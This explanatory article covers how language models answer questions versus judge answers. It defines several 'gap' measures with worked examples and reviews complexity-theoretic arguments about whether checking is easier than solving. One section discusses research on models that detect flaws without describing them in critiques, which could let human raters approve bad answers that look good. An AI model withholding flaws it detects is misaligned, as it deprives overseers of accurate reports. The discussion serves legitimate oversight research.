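# The gap between generating and recognizing correct answers in language models

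## Answering a question and judging an answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. People mostly use it by giving it a question or an instruction, called a prompt. It can also judge whether a given answer to a question is right. Researchers call answering a question generation and judging an answer verification. A model that is good at one is not necessarily good at the other. Models sometimes accept correct answers that they almost never produce, and sometimes reject correct answers that they have produced themselves.

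The model that answers a question is the solver, and the model that judges the answer is the verifier. A single model can do both jobs. Picking the best of several answers is a slightly different task, called discrimination. "Recognition" covers both verification and discrimination.

### How a model produces an answer

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train these systems, gives the standard description. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. For a text of three tokens a, b and c:

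P(a, b, c) = P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a, b)

The bar means "given". To answer a prompt, the software draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until it draws a token that marks the end. Later tokens can retract an earlier statement, but the software doesn't go back and change it.

Because each token is chosen at random, weighted by its probability, the same prompt can lead to different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

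How a model responds to a question also depends on its stage of training. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Lambert gave two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models gave the correct answer, but a user would have had to pick it out from the rest of the base model's text.

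Many models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, which is called chain of thought. Researchers originally got models to do this by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Since every token depends on the ones before it, these steps become part of the input for the final answer. Reasoning models, which became common from late 2024, write long chains of thought without being asked.

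Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model samples several answers to each of many questions, a program scores each answer 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect, and training makes the correct answers more probable. In one of Lambert's examples, the model has to find the sum of all primes below 20, and the program only has to compare the final number with 77. For computer code, the program runs the answer against a set of tests. Because the judgment comes from outside the model, the method works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers.

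Sampling several answers and keeping one is also useful after training. Majority voting, or self-consistency, keeps the most common final answer and needs no judge. In best-of-N sampling, a judge scores each of N answers and the software keeps the highest-scoring one, leaving the model unchanged. Suppose a solver gets a question right in 60% of its samples. Among five samples, right answers form a majority about 68% of the time, while at least one is right about 99% of the time. A judge that never erred would therefore beat majority voting by about 30 percentage points, which explains much of the interest in verification. Neither method helps when the right answer is missing from the samples. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials.

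### The same model as a judge

The same language model can answer a question and then judge the answer, given only a second prompt. The simplest such prompt repeats the question, adds the answer and ends with "Is this answer correct?"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, developed a version of this that later researchers have often followed. They used language models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They sampled an answer from the model, then gave the model the question again with that proposed answer, followed by "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False". They read off the probability the model assigned to "(A)" instead of sampling the next token, and called this probability P(True). It has an advantage over a plain yes or no because it ranks an answer at 0.9 above one at 0.6, even though both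 count as true.

A model's probabilities require more careful interpretation after post-training. Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities of a model trained on human preferences matched its success rate poorly until the researchers rescaled them with a temperature of 2.5.

They also showed the verifier other sampled answers before asking it to judge one. For a question about the third president of the United States, the prompt listed five samples (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again, George Washington) and then asked only whether Monroe was correct. Seeing the alternatives clearly improved the verdicts on tasks with short answers, but helped less on programming and on mathematics problems with long solutions.

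Other prompts have the judge reason in words before it gives a verdict. Lambert reprints a well-known one for comparing two chat answers. The judge gets the question and both answers, and must first explain its comparison, ignoring the answers' order and length, then finish with a letter for the winner or for a tie. The prompt includes the warnings about order and length because judges of this kind tend to be biased by both.

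### Five answers to one question

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the two jobs with a school arithmetic word problem. Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes. How much does she earn? The solver samples five answers, and the verifier judges each one.

| Sampled answer | Right or wrong | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes is 0.833 hours, times $12 makes $10 | Right | Accepted |
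| 50 minutes is 5/6 of an hour, times $12 makes $10 | Right | Accepted |
| 50 minutes is 0.5 hours, times $12 makes $6 | Wrong | Rejected |
| $12 an hour is $0.20 a minute, times 50 makes $10 | Right | Rejected |
| 50 minutes is 0.5 hours, which makes $6, plus a $2 bonus makes $8 | Wrong | Accepted |

The solver is right three times out of five (60%). The verifier accepts three answers, two of them right, so keeping only the accepted ones raises accuracy to 66.7%. Song and colleagues call this improvement the generation-verification gap, though other researchers use similar names for other measures. The verifier makes two mistakes. It accepts the last answer because the bonus seems right, although the question mentions no bonus. It rejects the fourth because it judges the first step to be wrong, although $12 divided by 60 is $0.20. A majority vote over the same five answers returns the right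 answer, $10, without using the verifier.

So the filter helps a little, but it misses an error that a schoolchild would catch. There are reasonable arguments for expecting models in general to do better than this, and reasonable arguments for expecting them to do worse.

### Two opposed expectations

People usually expect judging an answer to be easier than producing one. They often can't recall a name that they would immediately recognize in a list, and *Image Clarity Affects Tip-of-the-Tongue Rates for Faces* describes the common experience of recognizing a face but being unable to recall the name. But the psychologist Endel Tulving found that people with the right cue could recall some words that they had just failed to recognize.

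Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, draw the same comparison for language models and add a structural reason. To answer "What is the capital of France?", a model must build a name from its entire vocabulary, and each further token is another chance to go wrong, whereas "Is Paris the capital of France?" only requires it to choose between two words. Random guessing would also get the second question right half the time, so the raw success rates are not directly comparable. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that producing valid text is in a sense harder than judging it, because it implicitly involves deciding whether each candidate is valid. Lambert writes that telling a good answer from a bad one is "far easier" than producing a good one, for humans and models alike, and treats this as close to common knowledge among people who train models.

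In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the correct answer to begin with. They argued that a request to check an answer adds no new information about the problem. A well-trained model with a well-written prompt should already have given its best response, so the extra request can only move it away from that response. In their experiments, the models mostly lost accuracy when they revised their answers, which fits this argument.

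Kadavath and colleagues raise a related concern that when a model judges its own samples, they may lie close to its own boundary between valid and invalid, where the two are hardest to tell apart, while mistakes from other sources may lie further away. They also point out that a model typically has no explicit way to tell its own tokens from tokens supplied by someone else.

The argument of Huang and colleagues relies heavily on the premise that the first answer is already the model's best, and sampling weakens that premise. In the babysitting example, the solver reaches $10 in three of five samples, so a user who gets the $6 answer has not seen the solver's best. A verifier that reads "50 minutes is 0.5 hours" also has a specific false statement to detect. The argument looks much stronger for Kalai's birthday. If training left no usable trace of the date, a second prompt cannot recover it,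 and the verdict is as much a guess as the answer was. Which expectation is correct probably depends a good deal on the kind of question and on whether the model could have answered it at all.

### What depends on it

Developers already train models on other models' verdicts. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model decides which of two answers better fits a written principle, and its choices replace human ratings. Developers use model ratings partly because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs about a dollar or more, and a model comparison less than a cent. He adds that human ratings are noisy but not very biased, while model ratings are consistent but biased, so the model's errors recur systematically in the training data.

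Song and colleagues study a single model that samples answers, judges them, and trains on the ones it accepts. With the five babysitting answers, the model would train on a solution that invents a bonus and discard a correct one. It can still improve, since the accepted answers are more accurate than the full set. If its verdicts were no better than chance, it would on average be training on its own unfiltered output.

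Models also grade the work of other models in tests that would be too slow or expensive for human graders. Davidson and colleagues, for example, used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to mark the outputs in their experiments on the gap between generating and recognizing correct answers. Their grader could compare each output with the true answer, which makes grading much easier. A grader without a true answer, such as one scoring essays or advice, has to rely on its own ability to recognize a good response. Developers now also use scores from model graders as rewards in training. They give the grader a list of criteria for each prompt (a rubric), which narrows what it has to judge, though it still has to decide whether the response meets them.

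When a user asks a chatbot whether it is sure, a "yes" is informative only if the model says it more often about right answers than about wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that when their largest model gave an answer a P(True) above one half, that answer was far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. For their main result, however, they put twenty worked examples in the prompt and showed the model several of its own samples for comparison, and a user who types "are you sure?" provides neither. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and was typically near 50%.

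## Different measurements that are all called the gap

The rise from 60% to 66.7% in the babysitting example is a generation-verification gap as Song and colleagues define it. Other researchers use the same name, or a similar one, for different quantities. Some of these can have opposite signs for the same model, so a reported "gap" means little unless the reader knows how the researchers computed it.

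Three numbers are enough to compare most measurements of the gap: the solver's accuracy (p), the share of right answers that the verifier accepts (the true positive rate, t), and the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false positive rate, f). The following example uses two hypothetical models that each judge their own answers.

- Model A has p = 0.6, t = 0.9 and f = 0.4. Out of 1,000 answers, 600 are right, and the verifier accepts 540 of those along with 160 of the 400 wrong ones.
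- Model B has p = 0.9, t = 0.95 and f = 0.7. Its verifier accepts 855 of the 900 right answers and 70 of the 100 wrong ones.

Suppose for now that all questions are equally hard, so that the same three numbers apply to each of them.

### Verification accuracy minus answer accuracy

The most literal way to ask whether a model checks better than it answers is to subtract one accuracy from the other. Verification accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, which includes both accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones:

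verification accuracy = pt + (1 − p)(1 − f)

This comes to 0.78 for Model A, which is 0.18 above its answer accuracy, and 0.885 for Model B, which is 0.015 below its answer accuracy. Davidson and colleagues define this difference for a model that judges its own samples.

The difference depends heavily on the base rate, the share of answers that are right. Suppose a solver is right 10% of the time and its verifier rejects everything. The verdicts are correct 90% of the time and the difference is +0.8, yet the verifier never accepts a right answer. Model B has the opposite problem. Its verifier can tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but its accuracy is just below the 0.9 it would get by accepting every answer, because the solver is right 90% of the time.

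When the candidate answers come from a user, Davidson and colleagues subtract the score a verifier would get by always giving the same verdict, using whichever verdict scores higher. If a tenth of the candidates are wrong, always saying yes scores 0.9, so a verifier has to exceed 0.9 to get any credit. In their experiments they report balanced accuracy, which gives right and wrong candidates equal weight, so always saying yes scores 0.5. Model A's balanced accuracy is 0.75 and Model B's is 0.625, so both verifiers beat guessing. Balanced accuracy still isn't directly comparable with answer accuracy.

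### Accuracy after filtering

Song and colleagues measure what the verdicts do to the answers. Their definition is:

generation-verification gap = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f)

In this formula f stands for the solver, not the false positive rate. J is the average quality of the answers, which equals accuracy if a right answer counts 1 and a wrong one 0. The verifier gives each answer a score û, the function w turns the score into a weight, and f[w(û)] is the solver with its answers to each question reweighted by w(û). The simplest w discards answers that score below a threshold by giving them weight 0, and gives the rest weight 1. A weight that grows exponentially with the score corresponds to a common form of reinforcement learning.

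Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use a simpler quantity that they call verifier gain. It is the verifier's precision, meaning the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the solver's accuracy:

verifier gain = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) − p

Model A's verifier accepts 700 answers, 540 of them right, so its precision is 0.771 and its gain is +0.171. Model B's verifier accepts 925 answers, 855 of them right, so its precision is 0.924 and its gain is +0.024. For a single question with yes-or-no verdicts, verifier gain equals the generation-verification gap.

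So Model B's verifier improves its answers even though its verification accuracy is below its answer accuracy. Rearranging the formula gives the condition for this:

verifier gain = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Unless the solver is always right or always wrong, or the verifier accepts nothing, everything here except t − f is positive. The gain is therefore positive exactly when t is greater than f, meaning the verifier accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. Model B's verifier accepts 70% of wrong answers, but it accepts 95% of right ones, so its gain is still positive.

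Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. A solver that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, and its remaining errors are probably subtle. They therefore divide the improvement on each question by the maximum possible improvement, 1 − p, and average the results over questions. The relative gap is 0.43 for Model A and 0.24 for Model B. In their experiments, with some ways of prompting the verifier, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model, while the absolute gap showed no similar trend.

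Verifier gain describes what happens if the solver can keep trying until the verifier accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the formula for a limited number of attempts N, counting it as a failure if the verifier accepts none of them:

success = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = pt + (1 − p)f

Here, s is the chance that the verifier accepts any one answer. With a single attempt, Model A succeeds 54% of the time, less than the 60% it would get without a verifier. With two attempts it reaches 70%, and with five about 77%, close to its maximum. Iyengar found the same loss with a single attempt when using real verdicts. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, filtering a programming agent's only attempt lowered the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%. The verifier rejected correct fixes, and the agent had no second attempt.

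### The better of two answers

An older set of measures comes from Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. The authors, who worked at OpenAI, compared three abilities by how good an answer each of them yields:

- **G (generator):** the average quality of a single answer.
- **D (discriminator):** the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the model's own estimate of whether each contains a flaw.
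- **C (critique):** the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by how serious a flaw the model's written critique of each one points out. A person, or a program on the artificial tasks, checks whether the critique is valid.

The generator-discriminator gap is D minus G, the generator-critique gap is C minus G, and the critique-discriminator gap is D minus C.

With yes-or-no verdicts the first of these is easy to work out. The verifier can only help if one answer is right and the other wrong, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). If it accepts one and rejects the other, the software keeps the accepted one, and if it gives both the same verdict, the software picks at random. The right answer then wins with probability ½ + (t − f)/2, compared with ½ for a blind choice. So:

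generator-discriminator gap = p(1 − p)(t − f)

This is +0.12 for Model A and +0.0225 for Model B. The expression is also the numerator of verifier gain, so the two measures always agree on whether a verifier helps.

Saunders and colleagues gave two reasons for having a model choose between two answers instead of measuring the accuracy of its verdicts. The choice doesn't depend on the base rate the way verification accuracy does. It also tests whether the model can compare answers to the same question, whereas a verifier that judges answers to many questions can score well by noticing which questions are difficult.

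All these formulas assume that an answer is either right or wrong. Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers also speak of a gap where quality is a matter of taste, as when a model prefers a stronger model's output to its own but can't match it. Saunders and colleagues mainly studied summaries of one aspect of a text, which also have no single right answer, so they asked people to rate the summaries and compare them in pairs.

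*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the name for almost the reverse. It takes coverage, the share of questions with at least one right answer among the samples, and subtracts the success rate of the selected answers. A perfect verifier brings this difference to zero, so a large value means that the verifier is poor, whereas in the sense of Song and colleagues it means that the verifier is useful. Iyengar reports an extreme case with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, where coverage reached 98% but majority voting stayed near 43%.

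Li and colleagues (2023) measured generator-validator consistency, which is how often a model's verdict agrees with the answer it gave. *Generator-Validator Gap*, an online reading list, includes their work among the direct evidence that generating and validating answers are different abilities. In the simplest case, consistency is the share of a model's own answers that it accepts. High consistency doesn't make a model a useful verifier, because a model that accepts every answer is perfectly consistent, but its verdicts can't be used to improve the answers.

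| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification accuracy minus answer accuracy | pt + (1 − p)(1 − f) − p | +0.18 | −0.015 |
| Generation-verification gap and verifier gain | p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f) | +0.171 | +0.024 |
| Relative generation-verification gap | p(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f) | +0.43 | +0.24 |
| Generator-discriminator gap, best of two | p(1 − p)(t − f) | +0.12 | +0.0225 |
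| Coverage minus success rate, two samples | p(1 − p)(1 − t + f) | 0.12 | 0.0675 |
| Generator-validator consistency | pt + (1 − p)f | 0.70 | 0.925 |

Model A has the value 0.12 in two rows only because its t − f happens to be exactly one half.

### Where the wrong answers come from

The false positive rate depends on the wrong answers as much as on the verifier. Davidson and colleagues point out that a verifier asked about France's capital can reject "Banana" far more easily than "London". Suppose experimenters supply easy-to-spot wrong answers to test Model B, and its verifier accepts only 10% of them. Those figures imply a gain of +0.088. The same verifier accepts 70% of the wrong answers that Model B generates, so the gain from filtering the model's own answers is +0.024.

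Changing the solver can have the same effect. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, with the original tests as the verifier and a more thorough set to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model from 2023, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, a much stronger one from 2024. The better model's mistakes were harder to catch, so a false positive rate measured with one solver can't simply be reused for another.

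### Spotting hard questions instead of wrong answers

Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which causes problems when t and f are computed over all the answers at once. Suppose a test has two questions, and the solver gets the easy one right 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. The verifier can't tell right answers from wrong ones, but it can tell which question is hard. It accepts 90% of answers to the easy question and 10% of answers to the hard one, whether right or wrong.

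With 100 answers to each question, the verifier accepts 90 answers to the easy question, 81 of them right, and 10 answers to the hard one, one of them right. Pooled over both questions, t is 0.82 and f is 0.18, so the verifier looks good. Precision is 82% and the solver's accuracy is 50%, so the apparent gain is +0.32. But the real gain is zero, because a solver that keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer is still right 90% of the time on the easy question and 10% of the time on the hard one.

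As the solver keeps resampling a question, the accuracy of the accepted answer converges to the verifier's precision on that question. Lu and colleagues write that accuracy converges to the verifier's precision, but they compute precision over a whole dataset, and the result doesn't follow for that pooled figure. The easy question supplies 90 of the 100 accepted answers in the pool, while resampling leaves one answer per question. Song and colleagues' definition avoids the problem by reweighting the answers within each question. Pooled precision is still the right figure for a system that may leave questions unanswered, since 82% of the answers it accepts are right.

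Lu and colleagues tested their measure by resampling up to ten times with 144 pairs of solver and verifier. The predicted gains correlated with the measured gains, more strongly with ten attempts than with three. This supports using verifier gain to compare pairs, although a strong correlation is possible even if every prediction is double the measured gain.

Iyengar found an error of about that size. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, he compared the majority verdict from nine language-model judge calls with the verdict from a single call. With 16 samples per question, the prediction from pooled rates was that the extra calls would raise the success rate by 7.3 percentage points, but the actual increase was 3.3. A prediction based on each question's own rates was within 0.2 points of the actual increase. The effect was smaller for the verifier on SWE-Bench Verified. The verifier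 had a 0.79 chance of scoring a right answer above a wrong one when the two could come from different problems, and a 0.75 chance when both came from the same problem.

### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't describe

Saunders and colleagues measured their gaps on summarization and on four artificial tasks whose answers a program can check. These were adding two six-digit numbers, sorting words alphabetically, answering multiple-choice questions about a text (RACE), and finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions (3-SAT). They used five base models of different capability and trained each one on answering, judging and critiquing together, so that it could use what it learned for one job in the others.

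The generator-discriminator and generator-critique gaps were positive except where a model couldn't do the task at all. The critique-discriminator gap was positive for summarization and 3-SAT, where choosing answers by the models' verdicts gave better results than choosing by their critiques, and negative for addition and RACE. It showed no clear trend with scale, staying about the same for summarization, possibly shrinking on most of the artificial tasks, and growing on RACE.

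A negative critique-discriminator gap may come from the measurement method. Suppose Model A's critiques point out a real flaw in 60% of its wrong answers, and its verifier rejects the same share. The human checker throws out every invalid critique, so no right answer is penalized, while the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of right answers. Choosing between two answers by critique then adds 0.144 to accuracy, while choosing by the verifier's verdicts adds 0.12. The gap is therefore −0.024, even though the critiques catch no more wrong answers than the verifier does. Saunders and colleagues suspected that this explained their negative results but did not test it on those tasks. In a separate experiment, they removed the human check and had the model rate its own critiques. These ratings were worse than the model's direct verdicts at telling honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones.

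The positive gap worried them because they wanted to use critiques to train models on tasks that people can't evaluate unaided. In their experiments, readers found the planted flaw in a misleading summary 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without. But if a model can tell that an answer is bad and can't explain why, the person rating it is likely to miss the flaw and approve it. Training on such ratings would reward bad answers that look good. Using the model's verdicts directly is also difficult, because someone has to supply correct labels to train them. If nobody knows about a certain kind of security hole, nobody can label the code that contains it, though people might well recognize the hole once a critique describes it.

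A positive gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model detected a particular flaw and didn't mention it. A person can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph without being able to say how. Saunders and colleagues also suggest that their models might have recognized a summary's author by style and learned that some authors make more mistakes, in which case there was no specific flaw to describe.

Later work found cases where critiques caught bugs that a discriminator missed. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained discriminators to predict whether someone had inserted a bug into a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critiques still caught the bug about 54% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator doesn't bring out everything a model knows, and left the gap to future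 research. Because they selected these cases for the discriminator's failures, the figure can't show which method is better overall. But it suggests that discriminator accuracy is a poor measure of what a model knows, and therefore that a small critique-discriminator gap is weak evidence that the model describes every flaw it could detect.

A judge can also give a bad explanation for a correct verdict, which none of the formulas would capture. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) therefore scores explanations separately, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check whether the judge named the error that the experimenters planted. The judge gets no credit for saying only that the other answer is better, or for pointing to a different error. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a check in which GPT-4o looks for reviews that reject a program while arguing that it is correct, or accept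 it while arguing that it is incorrect.

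## Is checking an answer easier than finding one? The theoretical arguments

People who expect a model to improve its answers by checking them usually rely, whether they spell it out or not, on an argument with four premises:

1. Checking an answer takes less work than finding one.
2. The model can carry out the check.
3. It checks its own answers as well as it checks anyone else's.
4. It acts correctly on its verdict, so it keeps the answers it judges right and replaces the ones it judges wrong.

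If all four premises are true, a model can improve its answers by checking them. Premises 2 to 4 are about particular models, so only experiments can test them. Premise 1 is about tasks, and mathematicians had results on it long before language models existed. "Less work" can mean less computation or being easier to learn from examples.

### Problems whose solutions are easy to check

The usual support for premise 1 comes from complexity theory, which studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. 3-SAT, one of the tasks that Saunders and colleagues gave their models, is a standard example. Suppose x, y and z can each be true or false, and all of these conditions have to hold:

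1. x or y or z
2. x or y or not z
3. x or not y or z
4. not x or y or z
5. not x or y or not z
6. not x or not y or z
7. not x or not y or not z

Someone proposes that x is false and that y and z are true. We can confirm this in one pass down the list, because y satisfies conditions 1 and 2, z satisfies condition 3, and "not x" satisfies the other four.

Finding that answer takes more thought. If x were true, conditions 4 and 5 would force y to be true whatever z is, while 6 and 7 would force y to be false. So x is false. Conditions 1 and 2 then force y to be true, and condition 3 forces z to be true. The alternative is to try all eight combinations. With 50 variables there are about a quadrillion combinations, but checking an answer still takes only a single pass down the list. Programs use shortcuts like the deduction above, which often work well, but nobody has found a method that stays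 fast on every instance as the number of variables grows.

NP is, roughly, the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a program can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve, but no one has proved it. Davidson and colleagues write that for many problems generating a solution is "provably harder" than checking one. For problems in NP, that proof would require P ≠ NP. They also distinguish this computational gap from the factual one. The conjecture doesn't apply to naming the capital of France, because that involves no search of this kind.

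Developers already use this difference to train language models. *RLVE* (2025) describes software that generates problems and checks the model's answers. It makes a Sudoku by blanking out some cells in a finished grid, then checks the model's solution against the rules of Sudoku, so nobody has to write a program that solves the puzzle.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to reasoning in general. It treats a solution as a chain of deductions from the question to the answer. The solver has to find a whole chain that holds together, while the verifier only has to confirm each step. If every step offers three possible deductions, there are 59,049 possible ten-step chains, but checking one of them means reading only ten steps. This argument works when the solution includes every step and each step can be checked on its own. It's much less convincing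 for an essay, or for a final answer with no working.

### Claims that nothing is wrong

Adding an eighth condition, "x or not y or not z", rules out the only solution, so no combination satisfies all eight. No single combination can demonstrate this. A checker has to go through all eight combinations or follow a proof that covers them. Most complexity theorists believe that, for large instances, there is no short proof in general.

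Claims that an answer is the best possible are hard to check for the same reason. Each of the eight combinations breaks exactly one of the eight conditions, so none satisfies more than seven. It's easy to check that a particular combination satisfies seven, but confirming that seven is the maximum means showing that no combination satisfies all eight. Similarly, adding up the length of a delivery route is easy, but confirming that no shorter route exists may be as hard as finding the shortest one.

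Many claims that people want a model to check are of this kind. "This program has no security holes" is a claim about every input an attacker might try. One working attack refutes it, but failed attacks can't prove it, however many are tried. So a verifier can have good evidence when it rejects an answer but little when it accepts one.

### Writing a program that halts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to premise 1 more generally in a blog post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so examples from NP show only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. He gives a counterexample from outside NP. Writing a program that halts (eventually stops) is trivial, because it can print one word and stop. But no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program halts.

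*Halting Problem*, a University of Washington teaching slide, outlines the standard proof that no program can always tell whether another program will halt. Suppose such a program existed. A programmer could then write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is that it halts and stopping if the prediction is that it runs forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so the first program can't exist. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. As the newsletter Computer Things points out, a perfect bug finder is therefore impossible, although a checker may still succeed on a restricted class of programs.

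A generator asked for a program that halts can choose one that obviously does, while a verifier must judge whatever program it is given. A Sudoku solver has no such choice, because it works on the same puzzle as the verifier. Verifying that a program halts is also trivial if the verifier only sees programs that print a word and stop. A model that checks its own programs sees only the kinds of program it writes. The halting theorem rules out a checker that is perfect on all programs, but not a good checker for that model's programs.

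Whether checking is easier than solving depends partly on how many right answers a question has. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) considers both extremes. If a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can solve it can also check an answer by solving the question and comparing. Checking is then never much harder than solving, and may be far easier. With more right answers, solving gets easier. If half of all possible strings are right, a random guesser needs two attempts on average, but a verifier still has to distinguish the right strings from the wrong ones. The paper compares this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge may be hard to describe.

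A commenter on Wentworth's post made the same point with a pile of sand. Anyone asked for a pile more than six inches tall can make one of twelve inches, but checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes precise instruments. The commenter thought this did little harm to premise 1 in practice, because a verifier can reject any unclear case and ask for a taller pile. Others suggested asking for evidence along with the answer. For example, multiplying two very large primes is easy, but the obvious way to confirm that a number is such a product is to factor it, which is very hard. If the answer includes the two primes, the check is easy.

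One reply was that checking stops being easier when something is searching for answers that will fool the verifier, and that reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. The first commenter answered that a person can usually confirm a specific flaw once someone points it out. As evidence he cited the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code. In the entries he had looked at, laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly after someone showed it to them. Another commenter objected that fixing one reported flaw after another never establishes that none are left.

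The two sides seem to disagree mostly about what a verifier has to achieve. Rejecting every unclear answer lowers both the false positive rate and the true positive rate. That is worthwhile if new answers are easy to generate and an occasional missed flaw is tolerable, as with a homework problem, but not if a single missed flaw would be a disaster.

Undecidability doesn't always make generating easier than checking. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, compare finding true statements about a given program with checking statements that someone else supplies. Finding them is harder in their formal model, where the program is fixed, so the generator can't switch to an easier one.

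### A lower bound on generated errors

A model has to learn from data both how to find answers and how to check them, so the difficulty of each task depends on more than computation. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proved a theorem relating how often a model generates errors to how well its probabilities separate valid texts from errors.

Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. Assume that the training data contains only valid texts, so that bad data can't be to blame for the model's errors. The researchers then define a test that asks of each text, "Is it valid?" Half of the test consists of texts drawn from the training distribution, and the other half of errors drawn uniformly at random from E. The classifier is the language model's own probability with a threshold: it counts a text as valid if the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|,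 where |E| is the number of errors. The theorem is:

generated error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures calibration at the threshold. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to texts above the threshold and the total probability the training distribution assigns to them.

The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately.

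- **Errors that it accepts.** The test presents each particular error with probability 1/(2|E|). An accepted error has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the model generates it at least twice as often as the test presents it.
- **Valid texts that it rejects.** If the training distribution gives these texts a total probability q, they add q/2 to the misclassification rate. The model must give texts below the threshold a total probability of at least q − δ. Valid texts can take up only |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

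Adding the two parts gives the theorem. Its lower bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as in the case of a birthday that never appears in the training data. Suppose the model gives each of 365 dates the same probability and "I don't know" is not an option. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all and is wrong on half of the test. Since δ is zero here, the theorem's lower bound on the model's error rate when generating is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

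The factor of two arises partly because it is easier to guess right on a yes-or-no question. For questions with one right answer among C choices, Kalai and colleagues prove a version of the bound with the factor 2(1 − 1/C) and no calibration term. With two choices the factor is 1, so the bound no longer implies that generating an answer is harder than checking one.

The theorem implies little about models with a large δ. Standard base-model training keeps δ small, because if the texts above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would reduce the training loss. Post-training can increase δ. A system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly calibrated in this sense. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes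 hallucinations*, therefore apply their claim that generating is harder than judging only to calibrated models.

Even for a base model, the theorem doesn't show that the model will judge an answer correctly when asked in words. The researcher computes the classification from the probability the model assigns to the text itself. When a user asks "Is this answer correct?", the reply depends on the probability of "yes" after a different prompt, and the proof doesn't connect these two probabilities.

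The theorem doesn't support premise 3 either, because its test uses random errors rather than the model's own. The classifier accepts any answer whose probability is above a threshold, so it can't catch the model's most frequent errors. If a model gives the same wrong birthday in a third of its samples, for example, the classifier accepts that date because its probability is far above the threshold of 1/364.

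Conversely, a good verifier may be a poor generator. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for language models that score an answer by how much more probable it has become since an earlier version of the model. Such a model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones while its probability of generating a right answer rises by at most a constant factor. One of the paper's examples is finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. If a model originally found such a route once in a billion samples, doubling that rate would still produce only two in a billion.

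### Generating from a language without identifying it

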